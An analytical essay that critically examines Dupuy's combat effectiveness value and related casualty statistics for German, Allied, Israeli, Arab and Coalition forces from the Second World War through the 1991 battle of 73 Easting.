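Another of Dupuy's figures makes the German edge look larger. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) quotes his claim that German soldiers, man for man, inflicted casualties at about a 50 per cent higher rate than they suffered from the British and Americans. This figure compares casualty rates, so it may be compatible with the smaller figure for combat power. Dupuy believed that the ratio of two armies' casualty-inflicting rates, after allowing for posture, is roughly the square of the CEV, and the square root of 1.5 is 1.22. His evidence for the squared relation was poor. Geldenhuys and Botha found that he first derived it from data on 11 campaigns but plotted 15 points, later used data on 15 campaigns but plotted 11 points, and drew exactly the same line on both graphs.

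### Attempts to explain the German edge

The best-known explanation of the German edge is in Martin van Creveld's *Fighting Power* (1982), which compares the German and American armies. Van Creveld credited the Germans' organization, command system and unit cohesion. For example, the German army tried to keep men who knew each other together and to send replacements forward in groups, whereas the US Army mostly sent them in as individuals. Dupuy gave more weight to the German General Staff. Hartley and colleagues point out that van Creveld essentially started from Dupuy's numbers, so his book is not independent evidence of the size of the edge.

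Hartley and colleagues looked for causes in the wider society. They collected 33 statistics on industry, farming, education, health and finance for the four countries, and compared them with the average CEVs in the table, adding a value of 1 for Germany against itself in each war. Relative effectiveness had a correlation of 0.92 with electricity output per head, 0.80 with the number of pigs per head and 0.78 with steel production. They suspected that the pig correlation was an anomaly. With this many statistics and only eight data points, some high correlations are almost certain to occur by chance.

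Electricity does not explain the disputed case either. The equation they fitted to the averages gives the Germans a CEV of 0.80 against the Americans in the Second World War, whereas the engagements gave 1.23. They also estimated from their equations that American forces of the mid-1980s were about 1.8 times as effective as Soviet ones, but conceded that using steel output would have given the opposite result. They called the work a feasibility study, and it probably deserves no more weight than that.

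### Errors that end up in the CEV

The CEV is whatever the rest of the model fails to explain, so it includes every mistake in the earlier steps. For example, several of the Italian engagements came from the Allied landing at Salerno in September 1943. Anderson (1998), in *More on the QJM/TNDM Italian Battles*, went back to the Allied and German records and found that the original order of battle was badly wrong.

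| Weapons at Salerno | Original data | Anderson's count |
|---|---|---|
| US artillery | 525 | about 272 |
| British artillery | 321 | about 168 |
| German artillery | 394 | about 342 |
| Allied medium tanks | 488 | about 175 |
| German medium tanks, assault guns and self-propelled anti-tank guns | 290 | about 285 |

The original data gave the Allies more than twice as many guns as the Germans and about 1.7 times as many medium tanks. By Anderson's count, the Allies had about 1.3 times as many guns, and the Germans had more medium armour. Some of the apparent German skill therefore came from crediting the Allies with weapons they did not have. Anderson thought the correction would probably lower the German CEV somewhat, but he noted that the original data had also left out Allied naval gunfire, which strongly affected the later stages of the battle.

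An earlier check had moved the estimate in the opposite direction. Niklas Zetterling, a Swedish military historian, found in 1997 that the database overstated German artillery in the September and October engagements by about 100 per cent. The researchers had apparently assumed that every German corps and army had its own artillery, when these headquarters controlled only staffs and command units. Because the Germans had achieved the same results with fewer guns, Zetterling raised their CEV for Italy in 1943 from 1.2 or 1.3 to 1.4 or 1.5. He seems to have corrected only the German figures, and Anderson found the larger errors in the Allied ones.

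Mistakes like these are hard to avoid because the records are incomplete. Wainstein (1973), in *Some Allied and German Casualty Rates in the European Theater of Operations*, looked for matching German and American statistics from Normandy and northern France and found none. The microfilms of captured German records in the United States omit the personnel and quartermaster files, and few division war diaries survived. Wainstein warned that analysts tend to fill such gaps with their own judgement or a unit's authorised strength, and that others then take the results as fact.

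Hartley and colleagues reply that small random errors should cancel out over many engagements. That is reasonable for misprints and miscounts, but some of the possible errors always push in the same direction. Zetterling listed several:

- Dupuy's team seems to have set the values for defensive posture by professional judgement. The Germans were usually defending, so if these values are too high, the model expects too much of the Germans and hides part of their edge. If they are too low, it creates an edge that didn't exist.
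- The model counts guns and takes no account of how often they fire. American 155 mm howitzers in Normandy fired about 28 rounds a day in July 1944, compared with 12 to 15 for German 150 mm howitzers in Russia. Leaving this out understates American firepower, so the model credits some of its effect to the quality of American troops and makes the German edge look smaller than it was.
- The score for accomplishing a mission depends on the mission. A division that receives an impossible order gets a low score however well it fights.

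Lawrence agreed that the mission score is "fuzzy", but said he had no good replacement and would not want to do without it.

If the posture values were badly wrong, the German CEV should differ depending on which side attacked. In Hartley and colleagues' ten American engagements, it averages 1.24 in the three where the Germans attacked and 1.22 in the seven where the Americans did. Three engagements are too few to be conclusive, however, and when Zetterling ran his corrected Italian data through the model, the German CEV tended to be higher when the Germans attacked. This suggests that the model overrates defence and, if anything, understates the German edge.

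### The choice of engagements

Brown (1986), in *Colonel Trevor N. Dupuy and the Mythos of Wehrmacht Superiority*, argued that the engagements in Dupuy's database were unrepresentative, so even accurate data could give a misleading picture of the two armies. Dupuy defended his results. He had already claimed that the German edge held in attack and defence, with and without local superiority in numbers, and in victory and defeat. If that is true, the mix of battles would matter less.

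The estimates would still depend on which divisions fought. Zetterling noted that almost all the German divisions in southern Italy in the autumn of 1943 were mechanized or parachute divisions, which may have raised the German CEV. He did not want to exaggerate this, because many of these divisions were newly raised or had just been rebuilt after disasters at Stalingrad and in Tunisia. Hartley and colleagues chose their own sample for availability and convenience, and they describe parts of it as obviously unrepresentative.

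Lawrence complains that the US Army officers who criticized Dupuy had no significant collection of data behind them. He also thinks national pride was involved, since nobody objected when Dupuy used the same method to rate the Israelis above the Arab armies they fought. He may well be right about the motives, but Dupuy's sample could still be unrepresentative. Historians have since returned to the question with better access to documents. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a 2014 collection on Allied fighting effectiveness in North Africa and Italy, earlier writers often relied on the testimony of German generals.

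### Belleau Wood and the problem of fitting

Dupuy's organization reported that, in early tests, the QJM explained the outcomes of 95 per cent of 21 engagements that had not been used to build it. The organization never published a formal report on those tests, and Lawrence suspects that the percentages include corrections the team made after seeing the results.

Lawrence later ran a more open test of the QJM's successor, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM). *The First Test of the TNDM Battalion-Level Validations* (Lawrence, 1997) describes two runs for each of 76 small engagements. The first run assumed both sides were of equal quality. The second used a CEV calculated from the gap between the first run's prediction and the real result.

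Several of the engagements took place around Belleau Wood in June 1918, where US Marines attacked German positions. The Marines won at Hill 142, but the first run predicted a German victory. The second run gave the Marines a CEV of 1.5, and they won. The model reproduced the Marines' bloody repulse in the first attack on West Wood only with a German CEV of 2.3, and the result of the second attack only with an American CEV of 1.4. If these figures measured only troop quality, the Marines' quality relative to the Germans' would have more than tripled from one attack to the next.

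Over all 76 engagements, the model picked the right winner 68 per cent of the time in the first run and 84 per cent in the second. Simply betting on the larger side would have been right 67 per cent of the time. So without the CEV, the model was hardly better than counting heads, and the improvement came from a number that Lawrence had calculated from the known result. (Even then, it sometimes failed. At Mayache Ravine and La Neuville, the model had the right winner until he added the CEV.)

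Lawrence was aware of this, and wrote that the second run would be meaningless unless the CEVs were fairly consistent from one engagement to another. He thought that many of them were. In almost all the problem cases from after 1945, a CEV of around 2 for the better-trained side produced the right winner, and an analyst could plausibly have guessed such a figure in advance. But he did not treat all the leftovers alike. In three engagements during Operation Veritable, a British and Canadian offensive of 1945, the model gave the attackers a CEV of 1.3 over the Germans. Lawrence could not fully explain these values, and in two of the cases he thought the bonus went to the wrong side. It is hard to see why a leftover of 1.3 should be evidence of quality when it favours the Germans but a fault in the model when it favours their opponents.

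A fairer test would take the CEV from one set of battles and use it to predict another. The institute came closer to this with the battle of Kursk. It used a German CEV of 2.5 over the Soviets in a 2005 test, then raised it to 3 for further tests in 2006, partly because of the earlier results. Dupuy's organization also forecast American casualties before the 1991 Gulf War, and Lawrence reports that its estimate was the lowest and most accurate of those made public. That accuracy supports the model as a whole, but it is not evidence of how good German divisions were in Italy.

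### Casualties without the model

In his book *War by Numbers* (2017), Lawrence dropped the model and compared strengths and losses directly. He did so because many people would not accept a quality estimate that depended on trusting Dupuy's equations first. The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based on Casualty Effectiveness in Italy 1943-1944* (2019) gives his figures for 137 engagements in the Italian campaign:

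| Attacker | Engagements | Attackers per defender | Attacker's losses per defender lost: average of engagements | Attacker's losses per defender lost: total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 1.65 | 2.41 | 1.06 |
| Britain | 49 | 2.58 | 3.17 | 1.63 |
| Germany | 18 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 0.84 |

The force ratios here also use totals. The two ways of calculating losses give very different results for the Americans. In one attempt to cross the Rapido river, they lost about 48 men for every German, and leaving out that engagement would reduce their average from 2.41 to about 1.75. The totals are a better guide because a few small, lopsided fights distort them less.

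Lawrence reads the totals as support for a German advantage of 20 to 30 per cent over the Americans, apparently because 1.06 is 26 per cent higher than 0.84. But this counts German quality twice, since it would have raised the loss ratio when the Americans attacked and lowered it when the Germans did. If attacking affected both armies' losses equally, the German edge is the square root of 1.26, or about 12 per cent. This estimate ignores the odds, as the linear law does. Allowing for them under the square law gives the Germans a kill rate 1.28 times the American one, or a combat-power edge of 13 per cent. The choice of law therefore makes little difference here. The same calculation gives an edge of about 40 per cent over the British. Both results rely on few German attacks, with only 8 against the Americans and 10 against the British.

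Even the 12 per cent may be due to differences in how the armies recorded casualties. The Americans and British reported lightly wounded men who returned to duty from a divisional aid station, but the Germans did not. Lawrence estimated in 1997 that German casualty figures need to be raised by 20 to 25 per cent to make them comparable. If the figures from Italy still contain this gap, correcting it would leave the Germans and Americans about level, or the Americans slightly ahead, and would reduce the German edge over the British to between 10 and 30 per cent.

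Readers of the Dupuy Institute page also objected that the Allies were often attacking uphill against prepared positions, and that they made landings and river crossings that the Germans never had to attempt. Readers added that German commanders may have called off costly attacks sooner because they were fighting a long delaying action. Lawrence answered that these engagements covered fronts of 10 kilometres or more, too wide for a simple contrast between uphill and downhill. He accepted that the Germans sometimes abandoned attacks quickly, and gave two examples from Kursk.

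The results of attacks are broadly consistent with the casualty figures. The Dupuy Institute's *The Performance of Armies in Italy, 1943-44* (2019) reports that American attacks succeeded 43 per cent of the time at odds below 2 to 1 and 86 per cent of the time above that. This roughly fits a defensive posture that multiplied German strength by about 1.5 and a quality advantage that multiplied it by a little more than 1. At odds between about 1.2 and 1.5 to 1, the Germans won three of their six attacks, compared with 11 of 26 for the Americans. Six attacks are far too few to show whether the Germans had an edge of 20 per cent.

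On the Eastern Front, the difference is visible in daily loss rates, without any model. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Average Losses per Day in Division-level Engagements on the Eastern Front* (2023), German attackers at Kursk lost more than 3 per cent of their men in a day in only 2 of 124 cases, while the Soviet defenders did in 67. When the Soviets attacked at Kursk, they lost more than 3 per cent in 24 cases, and the German defenders never did. These percentages depend on the size of each force as well as its quality, so they don't convert directly into a multiplier.

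Lawrence knows of only three people who have published measurements of this kind: Dupuy, Zetterling and himself. All three worked with overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Their findings fit a German edge of 0 to 30 per cent over the Americans, a larger edge over the British, and a combat effectiveness value (CEV) of perhaps 2 to 3 over the Soviets.

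## Israel against larger Arab armies, 1967 and 1973

Dupuy also applied his model to the Arab-Israeli wars and again found an edge of about 2. In *Elusive Victory*, his history of those wars, he put the average Israeli CEV against the Egyptians at 1.75 in June 1967 and 1.98 in October 1973. The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* (2019) quotes both figures and warns against reading them as exchange ratios.

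Dupuy used much of the same data as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios in the Arab-Israeli Wars (1956-1973)* (2019), which covers 51 division-level engagements, including 16 from 1967 and 32 from 1973. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), he based his 1973 comparisons with the Jordanians and the Iraqis on only two battles each.

The same engagements allow a check that does not depend on the model. These are the totals for all of them:

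| Attacker | Engagements | Attackers per defender | Attacker's losses per defender lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 33 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Arab armies | 18 | 3.02 | 2.81 |

If attacking affects both sides' losses equally, as in the calculation for Italy, the Israelis had an edge of 3.0 under the linear law. Under the square law they had 5.1 times the Arab kill rate, equivalent to a combat-power edge of 2.3. That is fairly close to Dupuy's figures. However, the totals combine several Arab armies, and all but one of the Arab attacks were in 1973.

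The results of attacks support the same conclusion. Arab attackers lost every engagement at odds below 3.94 to 1 and won five of the seven above 4 to 1. Israeli attackers won 13 of the 16 engagements in which they were outnumbered. In Dupuy's model, with an Israeli combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 2 and a posture factor of 1.5 for the defender, Arab attackers break even at 3 to 1 and Israeli attackers at 0.75 to 1.

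### From 1967 to 1973

In 1967, according to Dupuy, about 328,000 Arab troops faced 200,000 Israelis, a ratio of 1.64 to 1. To overcome those odds, the Israelis needed an edge of 1.6 under the linear law, or 2.7 under the square law if all the Arab troops had fought at once. But Long, an officer who wrote a study of the war, dates the Sinai campaign against Egypt to 5–8 June, the West Bank campaign against Jordan to 5–7 June and the Golan campaign against Syria to 9–10 June. Some of the Israelis who fought Egypt and Jordan then fought Syria, which lowered the edge they needed under the square law.

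The Israelis also controlled the air. On the first morning of the 1967 war, their aircraft destroyed the Egyptian and Syrian air forces, mostly on the ground. A CIA study, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), concluded that air attacks destroyed too few Arab armoured vehicles to affect the outcome, but hastened the armies' collapse by frightening the troops. Israeli tanks drove around fixed Egyptian positions and attacked them from the side and rear, which the defenders had not trained for. Where the Israelis could not manoeuvre, as at the Garadi pass in Sinai, the Egyptians fought hard.

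Egypt and Syria spent the next six years preparing to counter Israeli aircraft and tanks. They increased their combined tank strength from about 1,600 to almost 3,800 and protected their armies with Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and guns. Egypt built shelters for its aircraft and gave its infantry two anti-tank weapons, the short-range RPG-7 rocket and the longer-range Sagger guided missile. Israel, meanwhile, concluded that its methods needed little change. It bought more aircraft and planned to attack enemy infantry with tanks without infantry support, as it had in 1967.

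Dupuy's Israeli CEV was 13 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1967, even though the Arab armies fought better in 1973. That increase is small compared with the scatter between engagements in the Second World War. Air power may also have contributed. If Israel's command of the air in 1967 is counted in the model as an effect of its weapons, less of that victory is attributed to the quality of its troops. Arab air defences cancelled much of this advantage in 1973, which would have raised the CEV even if Israel's troops were no better.

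### The Golan Heights, October 1973

Syria and Egypt attacked together at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973. Syria aimed to retake the Golan Heights, a plateau roughly 60 kilometres long and at most 25 wide that Israel had captured in 1967. The CIA counted about 950 Syrian tanks, 70,000 men and 600 to 700 artillery pieces, against 181 Israeli tanks, 7,500 men and 50 artillery pieces. Its study gives the odds as five or six to one in almost every category, but its figures work out to 9 to 1 in men and at least 12 to 1 in artillery.

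The last Israeli tank battalion had arrived two hours before the attack. Of the two Israeli armoured brigades, the 188th spread its 76 tanks across the south, while the 7th kept its 105 together further north. Fifteen hilltop outposts and an anti-tank ditch lay ahead of them. The ditch was five metres wide and two metres deep, with minefields on both sides and a bank of earth behind it.

The Syrians planned about 30 crossings of the ditch in the opening assault. Each crossing group had a tank with a mine-clearing roller, a tank carrying a bridge, and eight or ten ordinary tanks. The rollers often snapped off, and some tanks toppled from the tilted bridges into the ditch. The Syrians managed only about 11 crossings, enough for perhaps 110 to 130 tanks in the first groups. They used bulldozers to clear more crossings during the night.

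| Time | Syrian attack | Israeli defence |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon of 6 October | Three infantry divisions attack with their tanks | 76 tanks in the south, 105 further north |
| Night of 6–7 October | 1st Armoured Division joins the southern attack | First reserve units reach the front |
| Early afternoon of 7 October | Deepest advance, about 25 km | 13 of the 76 southern tanks still work; three reserve divisions are arriving |
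| 8 October | Syrians hold only a small pocket in the south | Reserves counterattack |
| Night of 8–9 October | 3rd Armoured Division and another brigade join the northern attack | 7th Brigade is still in the line after two and a half days |
| Morning of 9 October | Northern attack breaks at about 10:00 | 40 of the 7th Brigade's 115 tanks still work, counting 10 replacements |
| 10 October | Syrians are back behind almost all of the old line | Israel prepares to attack into Syria |

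The defence almost failed in both sectors. By midday on 7 October the Syrians held nearly half the Israeli-occupied Golan. Several Syrian tank crews drove into the Israeli area headquarters, apparently without realizing what it was, and others reached ground overlooking a bridge over the Jordan. The CIA thought the front had already stabilized by then, although neither side knew it.

In the north, the 7th Brigade held a gap about four kilometres wide between two hills. It had built banks of earth and firing positions, so its tanks could shoot and move with little exposure, while the Syrians crossed almost level ground. On the morning of 9 October, 13 Israeli tanks opened fire on the Syrian flank and rear. By the time the Syrians pulled back, some of the 7th Brigade's tanks had little or no ammunition left.

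### Odds on the map and odds at contact

The edge the Israelis needed depends on which odds one uses, so the table shows it for the whole front and for two smaller fights. The northern figures assume that half of Syria's 950 tanks went there.

| Fight | Syrian tanks | Israeli tanks | Edge needed, linear law | Edge needed, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole front, all at once | 950 | 181 | 5.2 | 28 |
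| North, all at once | 475 | 105 | 4.5 | 20 |
| North, in two equal waves | 2 × 238 | 105 | 4.5 | 10 |
| One skirmish on a pipeline road | at least 35 | 5 | 7 | 49 |

The two-wave case is the most realistic for the north, because the 3rd Armoured Division did not attack until the 7th Brigade had fought for more than two days. Each wave outnumbered the defenders by only 2.3 to 1, and the narrow gap probably kept many of the attackers' tanks from firing at once. All these figures assume a fight to the finish, but the Israelis only had to hold until their reserves arrived, mostly within 48 hours.

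In the skirmish, five Israeli tanks met a Syrian column and, by the Israelis' own account, destroyed 30 to 40 tanks and lost four. Broken ground largely kept the Syrians to the roads, so only the tanks near the head of the column could have fought back. The linear law is therefore a better guide here than the square law, and the Israelis needed far less than 49 times the Syrian kill rate to achieve this result.

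Losses give another estimate, but the Syrian ones are very uncertain. The Israelis estimated that Syria lost 650 tanks in front of the 7th Brigade. The CIA reported at least 166 wrecks there, counted after the Israelis had begun clearing the battlefield. The brigade lost or could no longer use 75 tanks, so these figures imply an exchange ratio of anywhere from 2.2 to 8.7. The top figure is hard to believe, because the CIA thought Syria might have lost 800 tanks in total by 11 October. That would leave only 150 for the south, where Syria made its main effort and where Israeli claims for just two skirmishes add up to 90 or 100.

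### Soldiers, position and air power

Dupuy's numbers give a rough idea of how much of the result was due to the troops. The Israeli CEV over the Egyptians was about 2. If it was the same over the Syrians, and the defensive position was worth 1.6, the top of Dupuy's usual range, the two together would offset odds of 3.2 to 1. The tank odds were 5.2 to 1, so air power, Syrian mistakes and anything else that helped Israel would have to account for another factor of 1.6, and also make up for the surprise that Syria achieved.

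The position may have been worth more than 1.6, given the ditch, the mines and the prepared firing positions. In *The Value of Field Fortifications in Modern Warfare*, Dupuy, Hayes and colleagues (1979) ran 14 battles through Dupuy's model, including the Egyptian canal crossing and one battle on the Golan. They ran each battle as it was fought and again with the opposite kind of defence. Fortifications strengthened the defender in every case, but this is weak evidence for how much they were worth, because the analysts produced the change by substituting one set of defensive factors for another.

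The Israeli attack into Syria is better evidence. On 11 October the Israelis advanced 10 to 20 kilometres against badly depleted armour, but resistance then stiffened. On 13 October a Syrian battalion with a few tanks stopped an Israeli brigade at the hill of Tall ash Shams, and Israel needed two airborne battalions and a night attack to take it. The soldiers on both sides were much the same as a few days earlier, but the Syrians now had prepared positions and rough ground.

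The Israeli air force flew 71 strike missions over the Golan on 6 October and 284 the next day. Troops at the front saw little of it, but the CIA credits the air force and the outposts with cutting off the leading Syrian tanks from their infantry and supplies. The air force lost 43 aircraft on this front in eight days. Dupuy argued that Arab air defences neutralized Israeli air power over the battlefields in 1973, leaving troop quality as the deciding factor. His argument seems too strong for the first two days on the Golan.

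There is still good evidence that the troops mattered. Eight tanks of the scattered 188th Brigade attacked the flank of a Syrian brigade and, by Israeli figures, knocked out 60 tanks. Israeli reservists fought in unfamiliar tanks alongside men they had never met. Syrian commanders kept sending units into the northern gap after the attack there had clearly failed, dispersed the forces that had broken through in the south, and had no reserve left when the Israelis counterattacked.

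### The Egyptian canal crossing

The same Israeli army did badly against Egypt that afternoon. It had fewer than 600 men in bunkers along the Suez Canal, about 250 tanks behind them in Sinai, and a sand wall about 15 metres high on the bank. The Israelis expected the Egyptians to cross at one or a few main points and to need six to eight hours to breach the wall.

Egypt had rehearsed the operation for years. About 2,000 guns opened fire, and infantry crossed in small boats on a broad front in 12 waves, 15 minutes apart. The first troops carried Saggers and RPG-7s and moved inland to ambush the tanks they knew would come. Other missile crews fired from tall mounds on the Egyptian bank. Engineers used high-pressure hoses to wash gaps in the sand wall in two or three hours. Anti-aircraft missiles covered the whole operation. The troops were to advance about ten kilometres and then dig in, so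 they could fight from prepared positions instead of manoeuvring.

Israeli tanks drove towards the besieged bunkers without infantry and ran into the ambushes. Within 24 hours, 150 to 160 of the 250 were out of action, although workshops soon repaired many of them. On 8 October two fresh armoured brigades attacked the Egyptian bridgehead but had fallen back with heavy losses by sunset.

Early accounts exaggerated the role of missiles in the 1973 war as a whole. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, the CIA could definitely attribute only 8 to Sagger anti-tank missiles, although the sample excluded tanks that Egypt held or Israel had repaired. The CIA still considered missiles the main cause of Israeli losses in the first two or three days, but it also blamed poor tactics and the late deployment of the tanks.

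The Israelis soon adapted by posting lookouts for missile launches, firing at the launch points and using infantry alongside their tanks. On 14 October the Egyptians left their prepared positions and attacked towards the Sinai passes. They lost more than 200 tanks in a day, mostly to Israeli tank fire, and the Israelis lost very few. The Israelis then crossed the canal themselves and cut off an Egyptian army, but they covered only about 13 kilometres a day, compared with more than 30 in 1967.

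Dupuy's CEV of 1.98 is an average over days as different as 8 and 14 October, so it would have been a poor guide to either day. The Israeli advantage also varied with the kind of fighting. The CIA reported that twice as many Arab tanks as Israeli tanks were wrecked over the whole war, but it estimated a ratio of almost 56 to 1 in Israel's favor in air combat. At sea, the Arab navies lost 12 vessels and Israel lost none.

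## 73 Easting, 1991: skill and technology together

The US-led Coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had about 795,000 troops. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, estimated that Iraq had 200,000 to 220,000 in the theatre just before the ground attack. By that estimate the Coalition outnumbered the Iraqis by nearly 4 to 1, although estimates of Iraqi strength range from 183,000 to 547,000. But in some of the war's hardest battles, the Americans in contact faced an Iraqi force as large as their own or larger, and still won with almost no losses.

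In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle set out to explain why the Coalition lost so few people. He was then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense. The Coalition had 240 dead, fewer than one in every 3,000 troops. This loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967, and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland in 1939 or in France in 1940. The best published forecast of losses was three times too high, the next best was six times too high, and most were off by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200.

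The rate of deaths per soldier deployed can be misleading, because it includes many people who never came near Iraqi forces. But VII Corps, the American and British force that fought the heaviest battles, had almost the same rate, with 47 dead out of about 143,000.

### Three cavalry troops against a brigade

The ground attack began on 24 February after almost six weeks of bombing. VII Corps swung round the western end of the Iraqi line and turned east towards the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The Guard's Tawakalna Division had moved into its path to cover the Iraqi retreat. Bourque (1997), in *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War*, calls it probably the best division in the Iraqi army, and finds that it still had more than 80 per cent of its equipment when VII Corps arrived.

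On the afternoon of 26 February, the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, scouting ahead of the corps, reached a mostly featureless stretch of desert near a north–south map line called 73 Easting. Its orders were to find the main Iraqi defences and pin them down until the heavier divisions behind it could attack. Blowing sand and rain had cut visibility to 400 to 600 metres, and at times to 100, and had grounded its air support. But the American tanks and Bradleys (lightly armoured fighting vehicles with a cannon and anti-tank missiles) had thermal sights, which detect heat and could pick out a vehicle at 1,500 metres or more, while the Iraqis had only ordinary optical sights.

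At about 4 pm, a troop of 9 M1A1 tanks and 12 Bradleys under Captain H. R. McMaster ran into the Iraqi position and attacked immediately. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The troops on either side did much the same, and by about 5 pm the three had overrun a brigade. After dark the Iraqis counterattacked the northernmost troop in several waves, with infantry on foot, and lost heavily. By the end of the battle they had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and the Americans apparently destroyed another of their own vehicles by mistake.

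Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, counted the vehicles on each side, which makes it possible to compare the odds in the theatre with the odds at contact:

| | Coalition | Iraq | Coalition units per Iraqi unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole theatre, troops | 795,000 | 200,000 to 220,000 | 3.6 to 4.0 |
| VII Corps against the Tawakalna and 12th Armoured Divisions, tanks | 1,273 | 465 | 2.7 |
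| 73 Easting, tanks and infantry fighting vehicles | 65 | 91 | 0.7 |

(The middle row uses Bourque's figures. It leaves out an American division that was in reserve, and makes no allowance for Iraqi losses to air attack.)

A force outnumbered 1.4 to 1, as the Americans were at 73 Easting, needs an edge of 1.4 to break even under the linear law and 2.0 under the square law. The three troops clearly had a far larger edge than that. *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe 1992), the proceedings of a conference on reconstructing the battle, puts the odds against them at 3 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the vehicle count from the same reconstruction. Researchers walked the battlefield soon after the fighting, interviewed the participants and went through the radio traffic, so this is one of the best-documented engagements in history.

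The fighting at Medina Ridge the next day was just as one-sided. A Guard brigade held prepared positions on a front of less than 10 kilometres, and an American brigade of roughly the same size attacked it head-on. Planners normally consider even numbers very poor odds for such an attack. In 40 minutes the Americans destroyed the Iraqi armour, killed 340 men and took 55 prisoners, and they suffered no casualties.

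### Iraqi mistakes

Western armies hide a tank by digging it into the ground and disguising the soil they remove. The Guard parked its vehicles on the surface and piled loose sand around them. These berms were the only landmarks on the flat desert, and the Americans could see them from thousands of metres away. The berms gave almost no protection. American crews watched their shells pass through a berm, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance. The cavalry made it standard practice to shoot at any berm, even when they could see no vehicle. The Iraqis had also laid few mines and built no real obstacles, although engineers had started work on positions in the area about two weeks earlier.

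The Iraqis' second mistake was failing to raise the alarm. An army normally posts scouts in front of its main position, and any of them can warn it with a one-word radio message. A missed call can also serve as a warning if the commander has agreed in advance to treat it as a sign of attack. At 73 Easting, the Americans destroyed the Iraqi outposts, and the main position apparently received no warning. Bourque adds that the division's commander had known since early that morning that a large American force was approaching. Either his staff didn't pass this on, or the Americans arrived before his orders did.

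The bombing made this second mistake worse. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted vehicles, so they spent much of their time in nearby bunkers. When the first tanks exploded, many of them thought it was another air raid and stayed under cover or ran to it. In one troop's sector, 18 minutes passed between the first contact with the main position and the first return fire. A captured lieutenant said he first realized he was under attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

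Iraqi artillery contributed very little. It could not follow moving targets, or even mass its fire on fixed points as the Americans drove past them. The Iraqis counterattacked that evening without proper artillery support, a smokescreen or any scouting of the American positions.

The Americans, by contrast, had kept a tight formation through a long approach march in a sandstorm. They hit with 182 of their 215 shots, or 85 per cent, at distances of up to 2,000 metres. That was better than they managed on peacetime firing ranges.

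### Biddle's case against single causes

Most accounts of the war credited one main cause for the low losses, and Biddle argued that none of them was enough.

Air power was the most popular explanation, but the bombing had left a large Iraqi force able and willing to fight when the ground attack began. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived it, and the Guard had lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks. Many conscripts on the border surrendered at once, but the Guard did not. At 73 Easting, some of its infantry stayed hidden until the Americans had driven past and then fired rockets at them from behind, and most prisoners gave themselves up only after their vehicles had been destroyed. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. They destroyed about 40 Coalition vehicles, or one for every 30 of their own. In 1967,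 Arab armies with 2,250 tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, or one for every 7.5 of their own.

Two pieces of evidence count against better ground weapons as the explanation. The US Marines fought mostly in 1960s M60A1 tanks, without thermal sights or the M1A1's armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the US Army's National Training Center, units with M1A1s regularly lost to a resident opposing force whose vehicles stood in for T-72s. I think the training results are the better evidence, because the Marines later estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on their front were empty at the time, so an old tank may have been good enough.

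By the time VII Corps arrived, the Republican Guard had turned to face the Coalition's wide sweep round the Iraqi flank, so the corps attacked the Guard head-on, from the direction it expected. Coalition strategy, especially the sweep, therefore does not explain the result, although some have credited it. Coalition numbers do not explain it either, because Coalition losses were just as low where the two sides were about equal in number.

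The remaining explanation is the poor quality of the Iraqi troops. Biddle agreed that they were far less skilled than the Coalition's, but he doubted that the gap was much wider than in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, or when British troops fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941 or Argentine conscripts in 1982. In each of those campaigns, the better army still lost people at ten or more times the Coalition's rate. This is the weakest part of his case. He conceded that skill gaps are hard to measure, and nobody had tried to compare these systematically.

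His own explanation combined skill and technology. As weapons become more lethal, he argued, a given mistake costs the defender more, but only if the attacker is skilled enough to take advantage of it. A defender who makes almost no mistakes gives the same weapons little to work on. (He later built this idea into a general theory of force employment.)

### Refighting the battle

Biddle tested the explanation by rerunning 73 Easting under different conditions in Janus, a US Army simulation that tracks each vehicle and decides the results of shots partly by chance. He varied two Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and lack of warning) and two American advantages (thermal sights and control of the air). No aircraft attacked in these runs, but control of the air meant that many Iraqi crews were out of their vehicles when the battle began.

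| American thermal sights | American control of the air | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Poor positions and no warning (the historical case) | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | None | Almost 50 |
| Yes | Yes | No warning | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Poor positions | About 2 |
| No | Yes | Poor positions | 39 |
| No | Yes | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No | No | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
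| Yes | Yes | Poor positions and no warning, but with a strung-out American advance | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. In these runs, each Iraqi tank waited at the deep end of a dug ramp, below ground except for its commander's hatch, and drove up to fire only when the commander saw a target, so the thermal sights had nothing to detect at long range. By the time the Iraqis showed themselves, the Americans were close enough for both sides to see each other.

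Correcting only one mistake was almost useless, because well-hidden tanks are easy targets at close range if their crews are in a bunker, and so are fully manned tanks at long range if they sit on the surface behind a heap of sand.

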